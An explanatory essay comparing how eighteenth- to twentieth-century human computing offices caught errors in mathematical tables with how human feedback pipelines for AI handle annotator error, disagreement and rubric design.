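# Error control in human computing offices and what it offers human feedback pipelines for AI

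## Human computing offices and human feedback pipelines

From the 1760s to the 1940s, governments and observatories employed people as "computers" to calculate mathematical and astronomical tables. A computing office was an organisation of these people, who worked to a common plan by hand or with desk machines. It usually produced books of numbers, such as the Moon's predicted positions for a year or the logarithms of the first 200,000 whole numbers. Navigators, surveyors and engineers relied on these numbers and had little means of checking them, so the offices developed routines for catching their own mistakes.

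A human feedback pipeline consists of the people, instructions, checks and software that turn human judgments into training or test data for an AI model. Its workers, called annotators, label, rank, score or correct material, much of it text written by a model. Like human computers, they produce many small results that hardly anyone later redoes, so people who run these pipelines might hope to borrow the computing offices' methods of error control. How well this works depends on the method and on a large difference between the two kinds of work. A logarithm has a correct value, but two competent people can disagree about which of two answers is better.

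### Three computing offices

The British *Nautical Almanac* helped sailors find their longitude. In the lunar-distance method, a navigator measured the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star, worked out the Greenwich time at which that angle occurs, and compared it with local time. Each hour of difference is 15 degrees of longitude. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne tried the method on a voyage to St Helena in 1761 and came within 1½ degrees. Dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and time, could be off by up to 10 degrees, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?* But the arithmetic for one lunar-distance longitude took four hours or more without precomputed tables and 30 minutes with them, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*.

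Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and had the data for the first volume of the Nautical Almanac, for 1767, ready to print by the end of 1766. Two computers calculated the first half of each year and two more the second half, and a "comparer" checked and corrected their work. About 35 people worked from home as computers for the Almanac between 1765 and 1811. One of them, Mary Edwards, had long done nearly all the calculation for which Maskelyne paid her husband. When her husband died in 1784, she took over the post in her own name.

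Small errors in the tables could cause large errors at sea. The Moon takes about 27 days to circle the sky and the Earth turns once a day, so an error in a lunar distance causes an error about 27 times larger in the longitude. An entry wrong by one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, could put a ship near the equator some 27 nautical miles from where its navigator thought it was. The office also did not stay reliable by itself. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac*, report that its accuracy later drew satire and criticism, and that the work seems to have suffered after Maskelyne's death in 1811.

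The French office grew out of a tax reform. The engineer Gaspard de Prony became director of the Bureau du Cadastre in October 1791, with orders to survey France so that the state could tax land less arbitrarily. Meanwhile the metric reformers had divided the right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90, and instruments with the new scale needed new trigonometric tables. In 1793 the government asked Prony for these tables and for logarithms of ordinary numbers, all to be more accurate than any existing table. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, dates the computing from 1793 to about mid-1796. Most of the computers only added and subtracted, on sheets that better-trained colleagues had prepared. The results filled 17 large volumes, each in two copies. They stayed in manuscript after the Revolution's paper money collapsed and the printer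 gave up.

Accounts of this office's size vary widely. Prony gave the largest figures, sixty or eighty computers in a report of 1801 and 150 to 200 in 1832. Roegel concluded from the salary lists that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. His rough calculation supports this. Computing about 400,000 values twice each, at 100 correct values per person per day, would take 8,000 days of work, which 16 people could finish in 500 days. He also thinks there may have been only two or three of the unemployed hairdressers who feature in many retellings.

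The tables were intended for surveyors, but people also used the unprinted manuscript to check other tables. The astronomer Delambre checked Borda's decimal tables against it before publication, so a wrong digit in the manuscript could have misled someone preparing a printed book. The later decimal places also mattered in measurement. Roegel repeats a nineteenth-century example of a balance that responds to one milligram in a load of 20 kilograms, or one part in 20 million. Calculating with such readings requires logarithms to eight or nine places.

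The third office, the Mathematical Tables Project, opened in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, with funding from the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a New Deal agency. Arnold Lowan, a teacher of mathematics and physics, led it. Its mathematical director was Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate from Cornell and had been keeping the books of a hat store. *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, written by the historian of computing David Alan Grier for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), gives the staff as 450 computers and 12 mathematicians. By 1946 the group had shrunk to about 60, according to a listener's notes on one of Grier's talks, *David Grier, Lessons from the Ancient History of Crowd Sourcing*. The same notes record that most of the computers had never been to high school. By contrast, earlier offices had mostly hired educated assistants who could work independently,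 according to Grier's *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (1998).

The project tabulated exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and much else, in 28 published volumes by Grier's count and 37 according to *Prehistory*, a history page from NIST, the US standards institute. During the war it also produced ballistics tables and tables for the LORAN radio navigation system, where a wrong digit could send a shell or an aircraft astray. Errors would have particularly harmed the office's reputation, since many scientists already looked down on relief work. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, states that users found few if any errors in the published tables. This suggests the tables were accurate, though an error count from a systematic recalculation would be stronger evidence.

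### One item through a feedback pipeline

Suppose a company is training a model to answer household questions. A user asks why the kettle keeps blowing its fuse, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is short, with advice to unplug the kettle because the heating element has probably failed. Answer B is long and friendly, but its advice is to fit a stronger fuse, which is dangerous. An annotator reads both and chooses A.

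Annotators often have finer choices than A or B. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used in early work on its Claude models. Training commonly reduces these ratings to a choice between the two answers. The resulting preference label contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It shows only that the annotator preferred one answer to the other. Both may be wrong, though Lambert notes that a model can still learn from the comparison.

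Next the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the reward model predicts a 0.73 probability that the annotator picks A. If the annotator does pick A, training pushes the two scores further apart, with a strength proportional to the probability the model gave to B, here 0.27. If the annotator clicks on B by mistake, training pushes the scores the opposite way, with a strength proportional to 0.73. So on this pair, which the model already ranks correctly, a wrong label pushes almost three times as hard as a right one.

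In the last step, the original model writes new answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators don't read most of the answers in this step. The method is attractive because a limited number of human choices can steer a far larger number of answers, but any fault in those choices also carries over to the answers nobody reads.

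Lambert explains that preference labels work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. A new model therefore needs new labels, much as a new year needed a new Almanac, so teams buy labels in rounds. In his example, a team signs a fairly small contract of about $500,000 for weekly batches over six weeks, and expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the late ones.

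Human annotators do more than choose between answers. Some write demonstrations, which are model answers for the AI to imitate, so any mistake becomes part of what it is trained to copy. Others score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "warns the user to unplug the appliance". Specialists supply the reference answers for tests, and a wrong reference answer causes every model that gets the question right to lose marks. Oversight reviewers examine an AI system's work or conduct for faults, for example by reading the log of what it did while carrying out a task on someone's computer.

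### How much of this work people still do

When developers first trained models with RLHF, people were the only source of good answers and reliable feedback. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says this changed with the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4. Weaker models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were not reliable enough to do this work. Since then, AI has replaced people very unevenly.

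AI has replaced human work most fully in writing demonstrations. Lambert judges that stronger models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear how far AI can replace human preference labels. Developers can use AI feedback, in which a model reads two answers and picks one, and academic studies find that these labels perform about as well as human ones. Yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they don't think it is easy to replace. Lambert states that the exact mix of human and AI data in the latest models is unknown.

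Some tasks need neither a human nor an AI judge, because a program can check the answer. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, as the prompt demanded. AI judges also do much of the routine scoring when developers test their models. According to a chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, the work left for people is mainly establishing the correct answers, working at the edge of what models can do, and designing the tests. Lambert adds writing new prompts to this list.

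This remaining work is expensive. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Daniel Kang estimates that one set of 600 high-quality annotations cost about $60,000, or $100 each, some 167 times the cost of the computing used to train a model on them. These are an outsider's estimates, but even if that ratio is ten times too high, the annotations still cost about 17 times as much as the computing. The shift probably also makes each human error matter more. When an AI judge scores a million answers, someone still has to check the judge, usually against a small set of human labels, where each mistake has a larger effect on the result.

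### Random and shared error

Human computing offices and human feedback pipelines both have two kinds of error. The first is random error, a slip that affects different workers on different items, such as a computer forgetting to carry the ten. If two computers each get one entry in a hundred wrong, and their slips are unrelated, both will get the same entry wrong about once in 10,000 entries, and even then they will seldom write the same wrong figure. Comparing their sheets therefore exposes almost all random errors.

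A shared error is a wrong result that several workers reach because of a common cause, such as the same source, method, tool or bias. For example, Adriaan Vlacq's logarithm tables of 1628 contained many errors, and Roegel notes that most of the later seven-place tables derived from them. Two such books could agree on a wrong digit because both had inherited it, and a reader who compared them would wrongly take the digit as confirmed. A shared method can also cause shared errors. According to Grier, Blanch quickly learned that people who do the same calculation by the same technique tend to make the same mistakes. Computing every number two or three times was therefore not enough, so she also tested whether neighbouring entries in a table fitted together.

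Annotators make both random and systematic errors. Clicking on the wrong answer is a random error. Suppose that 90 per cent of annotators would choose A over B, and that one click in ten lands on the wrong button. The labels will then favour A 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This understates the preference for A, but A still wins, and more labels will make that clearer. Suppose instead that annotators tend to favour the longer answer, a bias that Lambert lists along with a weakness for flattery and for answers that open well. With more labels, the reward model will only learn this bias more reliably. The annotators will also agree with one another, so a manager who monitors their agreement rate, the share of items on which two of them give the same label, will not detect the bias.

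The balance between random and shared error changes when AI does the judging. Manning's summary describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as steadier but more prone to systematic bias. Noise is roughly random error, and bias is one form of shared error. Human bias is low only in comparison, given Lambert's list of human biases. Still, a single AI judge that labels a million pairs is like an office in which everyone uses the same worksheet, and asking it the same question twice does little to reveal its bias.

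Grier's paper *Error Identification and Correction in Human Computation*, subtitled "Lessons from the WPA", is the direct precedent for applying lessons from the computing offices to modern labelling work. It appeared at a workshop in San Francisco in August 2011, when human computation largely meant crowdsourcing, or giving small tasks to people over the internet. Other papers at the workshop dealt with pricing these tasks and with mixing in questions whose answers were already known. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2012) credit Grier's paper with the insight that switching to a "worse" model of the work can give a better result. This fits his account elsewhere of Blanch's office, where staff did each calculation three to ten times and varied the method. Similarly, a second annotator who checks the kettle answers against a crude list of safety rules may judge them less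 well overall than a careful reader would, but still catch the stronger fuse that two careful readers missed because they both liked the friendly tone.

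## Deciding what counts as an error

Before an office can count its errors, it has to decide what an error is. For a table of logarithms, it only has to choose a tolerance, which is how far an entry may be from the true value. Errors in preference labels are harder to define, because sometimes there is no true value to compare a label with.

### Tolerance in the Cadastre tables

Prony's office wrote most of its logarithms to 14 decimal places but aimed to guarantee only 12. The computers reached most entries by repeated addition from a directly calculated entry, called a pivot. Because they added rounded numbers, small errors built up. Roegel explains that Prony carried 14 places to keep this build-up below half a unit in the 12th place, which is 50 units in the 14th. By that standard, a result 18 units out in the 14th place did not count as an error.

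The same result could still mislead someone who used it for another purpose. The Edinburgh mathematician Edward Sang, a harsh critic of Prony's tables, listed seven entries that were correct to 12 places but could round wrongly at the 10th. He checked them against his own 28-place logarithms, each of which he had calculated by two independent processes, according to his *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables* (1875). One of the seven is the logarithm of 26188:

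| | Value | Rounded to 12 places | Rounded to 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.41810 23322 49959 | 4.41810 23322 50 | 4.41810 23322 |
| Cadastre manuscript | 4.41810 23322 5014 | 4.41810 23322 50 | 4.41810 23323 |

The manuscript value is about 18 units too high in the 14th place, well within the tolerance. But the true value lies just below the point where the 10th digit rounds up, and this small error pushes the manuscript value above it. The engineer Lefort, who analysed the manuscript in 1858, therefore wrongly concluded that Vlacq's old table should have ended this logarithm in 3 rather than 2.

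Because the tolerance was explicit, a user could work out which entries might round wrongly at the 10th place. With a possible error of 50 units, these were the entries whose last four digits lay between 4950 and 5050. They made up about one entry in a hundred, and the user could recalculate just those.

Some modern feedback work follows the same pattern. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of AI agents on 200 professional tasks, such as working from blueprints or medical scans. Experts wrote 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria for the results, each stating the expected value, tolerance or property. When three experts independently graded AI-made work from 50 of the tasks, pairs of them gave the same verdict 99.8 per cent of the time. By contrast, *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to compare whole pieces of work from their own occupations.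 Those experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, although they spent over an hour on each comparison on average.

The first group didn't necessarily have better judgment, because the writer of an MKA rubric has already decided which features of the work count and given each a weight from 1 to 5. The graders never vote on those decisions. Much of the possible disagreement is therefore over the rubric, which one expert wrote and a second reviewed, rather than over the grading.

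### Why annotators disagree

In the kettle example, an annotator might choose the dangerous answer B by clicking the wrong button or by skimming past the advice about the fuse. Either would be a slip, and the annotator would probably correct it on a second look.

The instruction may also be unclear. When annotators are asked for the "more helpful" answer, one may count safety as part of helpfulness while another considers only clarity and friendliness. Asking them again won't reveal the problem, because each will repeat the same choice. Rewriting the question might help. In an experiment reported in *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference. With separate questions, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. Narrower questions may be easier to answer, but some of the original disagreement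 evidently came from the question.

Or the two answers may be about equally good. If both kettle answers gave safe advice and differed by a sentence, the same annotator might choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. Even where they had first called an answer "much better", the rate was only 73.9 per cent, and where they had called it "slightly better" it was 58.6 per cent. With so few repeats, the difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

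At the extreme, the annotator has no opinion but has to enter an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call such a response a non-attitude in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found that one person had scored the same routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

Finally, people may want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. In the paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely within every country. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Traits such as education and experience of toxicity, together with the content of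 the prompt, explained some of the disagreement. Slips alone would be unlikely to correlate with people's backgrounds in this way.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed count of causes. The researchers looked for pairs of answers where annotators chose different winners, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39 per cent of the MultiPref dataset, which has four annotators per pair, and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, often giving one pair several. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 per cent of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Prompts open to more than one reading contributed to 20 and 22 per cent, and mistakes in the answers to 14 and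 24 per cent.

The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. That is probably right, but the exact shares are less certain. When three of the researchers sorted 50 new examples from each dataset, their own agreement was only moderate, with Cohen's kappa at 0.59 and 0.58 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). One cause can also be mistaken for another. An annotator who seems to like long answers may have missed a mistake in one.

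*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups the causes differently, by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator. It also separates systematic from random variation. This second distinction is close to the one between shared and random error, and it matters most for error control. But votes alone seldom show which kind of variation is present. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes that in a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split may mean that one person has a different threshold for hate speech, or that one person misread the post. To find out, a manager can give the same person the item again, which exposes slips and close calls, and ask for a written reason, which helps separate unclear instructions from differences in values.

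### What agreement rates measure

Because disagreement has several causes, an agreement rate depends on the design of the study as well as on the annotators, and it can easily mislead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so higher agreement was not a sign of stricter selection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports about 63 per cent, but this is agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers.

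Agreement also depends on which items people judge. In Stiennon and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest, excluding comparisons where anyone was indifferent. On some tasks, agreement stays low. People in a study reported in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56.0 per cent of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

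Filtering can raise the figure much further. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, using a version of the measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five annotators scored each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the item if those were more than two points apart. If five annotators give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the rule keeps 1, 2 and 2 and rounds their average to 2, so the label says that the second answer is better even though two of the five annotators preferred the first. On the same measure, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.389 for the older HelpSteer2 when they kept every annotation. The two datasets differ in other ways, but filtering must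 account for a good part of the gap.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) re-examined MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different labels 50.1 per cent of the time. This is more disagreement than the InstructGPT figure shows, but a scale with more options gives annotators more ways to differ.

Whether this matters depends on the use, as it did with Sang's logarithms. Jha ranked six AI models by the experts' labels and again by the crowdworkers', and the order was the same. Changing the annotators typically moved a model's share of wins by about two percentage points, and most of the models were further apart than that. By Jha's estimate, two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5 per cent chance of swapping places, and in a ranking of ten models the chance that at least one moves is 86 per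 cent. The 4.3-point threshold is the closest thing in these studies to Prony's tolerance, because users can see from it which comparisons the labels cannot support.

### From agreement to accuracy

It is tempting to turn an agreement rate into an accuracy rate. Suppose each item has one right answer out of two, and each annotator finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

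agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives:

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73 per cent then implies that annotators are right about 84 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent implies about 76 per cent. The 76 per cent figure should not be applied to Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, because the formula assumes both parties are equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90 per cent of the time, 63 per cent agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 66 per cent of the time.

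A deeper problem is that the same arithmetic works when nobody makes an error. If 84 per cent of people truly prefer answer A, and everyone clicks the answer they prefer, two people chosen at random will still agree 73 per cent of the time. The formula therefore gives 84 per cent whether that figure is the annotators' accuracy or the share of people who prefer A.

Real datasets mix the two. If half the items are so clear that everyone gets them right, and the other half are matters of taste that split people evenly, annotators will agree on all of the first half and 50 per cent of the second, or 75 per cent overall. The formula converts this to an accuracy of 85 per cent, although nobody has made a mistake.

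Shared errors make the estimate too high. Suppose that on one item in five the worse answer is longer, and 90 per cent of annotators choose it for its length, while on the other items 90 per cent choose correctly. Two annotators agree 82 per cent of the time on both kinds of item, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90 per cent. The real figure is 74 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Shared errors can also mislead checkers of table entries, even though those entries have true values. Prony's two manuscript copies are almost identical, but Roegel found that where one has a wrong value, the other almost certainly has it too.

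Unanimous pairs of annotators can also contradict each other. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2 per cent of them, the experts preferred one response and the crowdworkers preferred the other. The two groups may still want the same things, because independent mistakes alone would produce a figure of about 9 per cent if every annotator were right 82 per cent of the time. Whatever the cause, two matching labels are fairly weak evidence that a label is right.

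### One label or a spread of judgments

A pipeline can reduce the annotators' judgments to one label per item, usually by majority vote, or it can keep the share of annotators who chose each answer.

There is a good case for using a single label when the question is clear. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticize current practice, accept that combining labels works when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and preserving it does harm. If one annotator in ten misclicks on the kettle question, a reward model trained on the full spread of answers would learn that a tenth of people want to be told to fit a stronger fuse.

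A spread also costs more to collect. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on the fraction of annotators who prefer each answer, but in one of its test datasets most comparisons had only one labeler, so the method could not use them. Small groups also give only rough fractions. If seven people out of ten prefer answer A, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons, but only about 2,600 of their sets of answers have ten or more annotators.

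The argument for keeping the spread of annotators' labels is that a single label hides how divided people are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a reward model called Skywork on MultiPref. Where annotators had agreed on a winner, the model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.84. Where most annotators had called a tie, it still gave 0.76. A model trained on such scores will learn to satisfy one side of a question on which people are split. Majority voting can also under-represent some social groups, according to earlier research cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). The paper also cites work that treats the choice of voting rule as an ethical decision.

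Ghafouri and colleagues object that both approaches assume the labels express preferences at all. They compared annotators' scores on similar prompts in the PluriHarms data and removed the least consistent annotators. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But the more consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. A manager who used this filter as a quality check would therefore make the model's safety standard stricter, perhaps without meaning to. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

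A single label seems right where an answer can be wrong, and keeping the spread of labels seems right where people have stable but different wishes. In both cases it makes sense to store every annotator's label, because the individual labels can't be recovered from a majority. Jha had to leave HelpSteer2 out of the comparison because the published version contained only combined scores.

### Which feedback tasks resemble table entries

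Mathematics problems with a known result, questions of settled fact and programs that must produce a specified output are most like table entries. The standards for checking them are still less complete than the standard for checking a logarithm, since facts can go out of date and tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. Persuasiveness, tone, length, literary style and the harmfulness of borderline requests are least like table entries.

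The wording of the question matters at least as much as the subject. The HelpSteer3 annotators gave an overall preference between two pieces of code and were instructed to consider comments and coding style. Their kappa was 0.897, compared with 0.896 for general conversation. The filtering may have hidden a difference, but these figures give no sign that an overall preference about code is any closer to a fact than one about conversation. By contrast, an annotator who wrongly answers "Does this program return the right total?" has made an error.

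Many items can be split this way into questions that have a correct reply and questions of taste. An annotator who is asked whether either answer recommends something that could start a fire, and misses advice to fit a stronger fuse, has made an error. When annotators disagree about which answer has the better tone, a manager who marks the minority as mistaken is only recording which taste is more common.

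## Dividing the work and writing the instructions

No computing office could hire enough mathematicians to calculate every entry in a large table, so planners split the calculation into steps that people with little schooling could do. How they split it also determined how far a mistake could spread and whether anyone would notice it.

### Prony's three groups

Prony said he would make his logarithms the way manufacturers make pins. He was thinking of the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, where Adam Smith describes ten workers who divide pin-making into tasks and make 48,000 pins a day. In the 1820s Prony recalled finding the book by chance in an antiquarian bookshop. Roegel treats this story with caution. Prony's 1801 report does not mention Smith, and the lectures that supposedly prepared him for the idea were at a school that did not yet exist.

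The plan divided the workers into three groups. Five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and decided how many digits to carry. "Calculators", who knew calculus, used the formulas to work out the pivots and prepared a sheet for each one. The computers filled in the rest of each sheet by addition and subtraction, then returned it to the calculators for checking.

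In Smith's factory each worker had a different task, whereas nearly all of Prony's computers did the same task on different stretches of the table. This helped control errors because any computer could redo another's sheet. Each stretch also started from its own pivot, so a mistake in one did not carry over into the next.

A salary list from late 1795, one of those behind Roegel's low estimate of the staff, names 63 employees in the whole Bureau, 18 of them computers and verifiers. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, also worked from the archives and counts 15 computers and eight mathematicians for the first calculation. For the recalculation and checking of the tables from late 1795, he counts 45 people, including 16 geographers whom Prony had hired to survey Paris. Even 45 is far below the 150 to 200 that Prony claimed in 1832. The story about hairdressers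 seems to come from an 1824 lecture by Prony's friend Charles Dupin, and Prony himself apparently never mentioned them.

The two historians also disagree about the schedule. Roegel thinks that two sections did the work in parallel and finished around mid-1796. According to Peaucelle, the office first calculated everything once, in nine months, and then spent two and a half years recalculating and checking with about twice as many people. By his figures, recalculating and checking took perhaps six times as much labour as the first calculation. He blames Prony for not planning for errors at the start.

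### Building a table by addition

The computers used the method of differences. For example, the gaps between the squares 100, 121, 144 and 169 are 21, 23 and 25, which are called first differences. These grow by 2 each time, and this 2 is the second difference. Someone who starts with 100, 21 and 2 can therefore continue the table using only addition: 100 + 21 = 121, then 21 + 2 = 23, then 121 + 23 = 144, and so on.

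Logarithms need more columns because their second differences also change. The calculators supplied up to six differences with each pivot. Between 10,000 and 200,000, the pivots were 200 numbers apart, which made 950 runs of 200 lines. Roegel repeats an estimate that a computer did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, enough for about 200 logarithms.

The computers worked on rough paper and copied their results onto printed four-page forms, each holding one run. The forms had a column for the logarithm and one for each difference. The headings of the difference columns included "Addit" or "Soust", for add or subtract, so a computer did not need to know that some differences were negative. Dashed lines divided the digits into groups, which made it easier to line up columns with different numbers of decimal places.

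The forms did not prevent every layout mistake. Between 163,100 and 163,150 in one manuscript, someone wrote the third difference in the column for the fourth, and the fourth in the column for the fifth. Still, the tables are least uniform in the first 10,000 logarithms, for which the office had no printed forms. This explains the uneven layout, but the differences in the final digits probably have other causes. The calculators used another method for these numbers, and the office may never have compared the two copies.

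### How one slip spread

Many of the errors that Peaucelle saw in the manuscripts affect a single digit, usually because someone had mishandled a carry. In a chain of additions, even a small slip can matter, because each line depends on the one before. A slip in the logarithm column makes every later entry in the run wrong by the same amount. A slip in a difference column grows:

| Column with an error of one unit | Error in the logarithm after 100 lines | After 200 lines |
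|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 | 1 |
| First difference | 100 | 200 |
| Second difference | 4,950 | 19,900 |
| Third difference | 161,700 | 1,313,400 |

The table assumes that all the columns have the same number of decimal places. Prony limited the growth of errors by carrying more places in the higher differences: 14 for the logarithm, 16 for the first difference, 18 for the second and so on. Even so, Roegel traced one case where the first difference at the pivot 81,800 was wrong by one unit in its 16th place. For more than a hundred lines this error was too small to affect the logarithms. Then it changed the rounding at 81,911 and 81,916, and the run ended on a wrong value.

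Suppose a computer has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a slip on each line. The chance of a clean run of 200 lines is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so about 172 of the 950 runs would contain at least one slip. With a pivot every 50 lines, 95 per cent of runs would be clean. The computers would make as many slips in total, but each would spoil about 25 entries on average instead of 100. But the office would need four times as many pivots, and only the calculators could produce those.

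The next pivot also served as a check. A computer continued the run until it reached a number whose logarithm a calculator had already worked out, and the two values should then have matched. But rounding alone caused some drift. The first run ended about seven units out in the 14th place, so a slip of a few units could be mistaken for rounding. A large mismatch showed that there was an error, but not which of up to a thousand additions was wrong.

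Roegel points out that the office could have made the table more accurate by working 100 lines forward from one pivot and 100 lines back from the next, so that no entry was more than 100 lines from a pivot. However, the runs would then have ended midway between pivots, where there was no directly calculated value to compare them with. Prony's usual arrangement gave up some accuracy in return for a check on every run.

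### Gaps in the instructions

The computers had to round numbers as well as add them, and the instructions for rounding were incomplete. On some sheets, the computer rounded each difference before adding it to the next column. On others, the computer kept an extra digit during the calculation and dropped it only in the final result. Roegel calculated what each method gives at the end of the first run, where the last four digits should be 6192. Rounding at every step gives 6204, and keeping an extra digit gives 6186. Two computers using different methods could therefore finish 18 units apart without either making a mistake.

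The office was also inconsistent about which differences to use. The general rule was to treat the last difference as constant throughout a run once the next one had become too small to matter. The office broke this rule in many runs, but following it could also introduce errors. At 15,000, for example, the office dropped the sixth difference. By Roegel's figures, a computer who kept the extra digit and made no mistakes would have ended the run before 15,000 off by one unit, and the run after it off by 35.

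These errors are smaller than the 50 units that Prony allowed, so they did not defeat the purpose of the tables. But more careful addition would not have removed them, because the computers were following their sheets or making a reasonable choice where the instructions were incomplete. Comparing the two manuscripts seldom exposes them, since most appear in both. Roegel concludes that "so much appears to have been left unspecified", and that Prony probably realised this too late.

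### Worksheets in New York

The Mathematical Tables Project divided its work more finely. Most of its computers only added. According to NIST, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by one-digit numbers, and only one or two people did division. The project had a few second-hand adding machines, which senior staff used to calculate starting values and verify results. In *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, Rankin describes how Blanch designed worksheets that broke each calculation into these basic operations. Workers could use the sheets to check one another's results before supervisors, and finally Blanch, reviewed them.

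Many of the computers had never learned to use negative numbers. Instead of teaching them, Blanch had them write positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red. A sign on the wall gave the rules. Black plus black made black, and red plus red made red. Anyone who had to combine black with red handed the sheet to another group, which did the subtraction.

That last instruction is probably the most useful one to copy. A computer who could not subtract only had to notice that the colours differed, and the sheet then went to someone who could. Prony's computers had no such clear instruction for awkward rounding cases, so the result depended on who filled in the sheet.

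### Guidelines, rubrics and step labels

Much like these worksheets, annotation guidelines and rubrics let people contribute to a judgment without working out everything it involves themselves. A guideline for household questions could include a rule like Blanch's: if either answer includes instructions to open, rewire or replace an electrical part, the annotator sends the pair to an electrician instead of choosing between them. The annotator has to recognise the subject but doesn't need to know anything about fuses. If 3 per cent of 10,000 pairs meet the condition, the electrician has 300 to read.

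Gaps in a guideline have the same effect as gaps in Prony's instructions. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers unsafely recommend a stronger fuse, and the rubric covers only clarity, politeness and completeness. Careful annotators may all pass those 40 answers, so their agreement rate would be high despite the error. It therefore makes sense to have several people try a new rubric on the same small batch and explain their scores before anyone uses it on thousands of items.

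Ordinary preference labelling is safer than table-making in one respect, because an annotator who clicks the wrong answer to the kettle question doesn't affect the label on the next item. Errors can carry forward when one worker's output becomes another's input, or when people judge a long piece of work step by step.

For mathematics and other reasoning problems, annotators often mark each step of a model's solution as right or wrong, rather than only the final answer. Unlike a mismatch at Prony's next pivot, these step-by-step labels show where the solution failed. They can also expose a solution that reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out.

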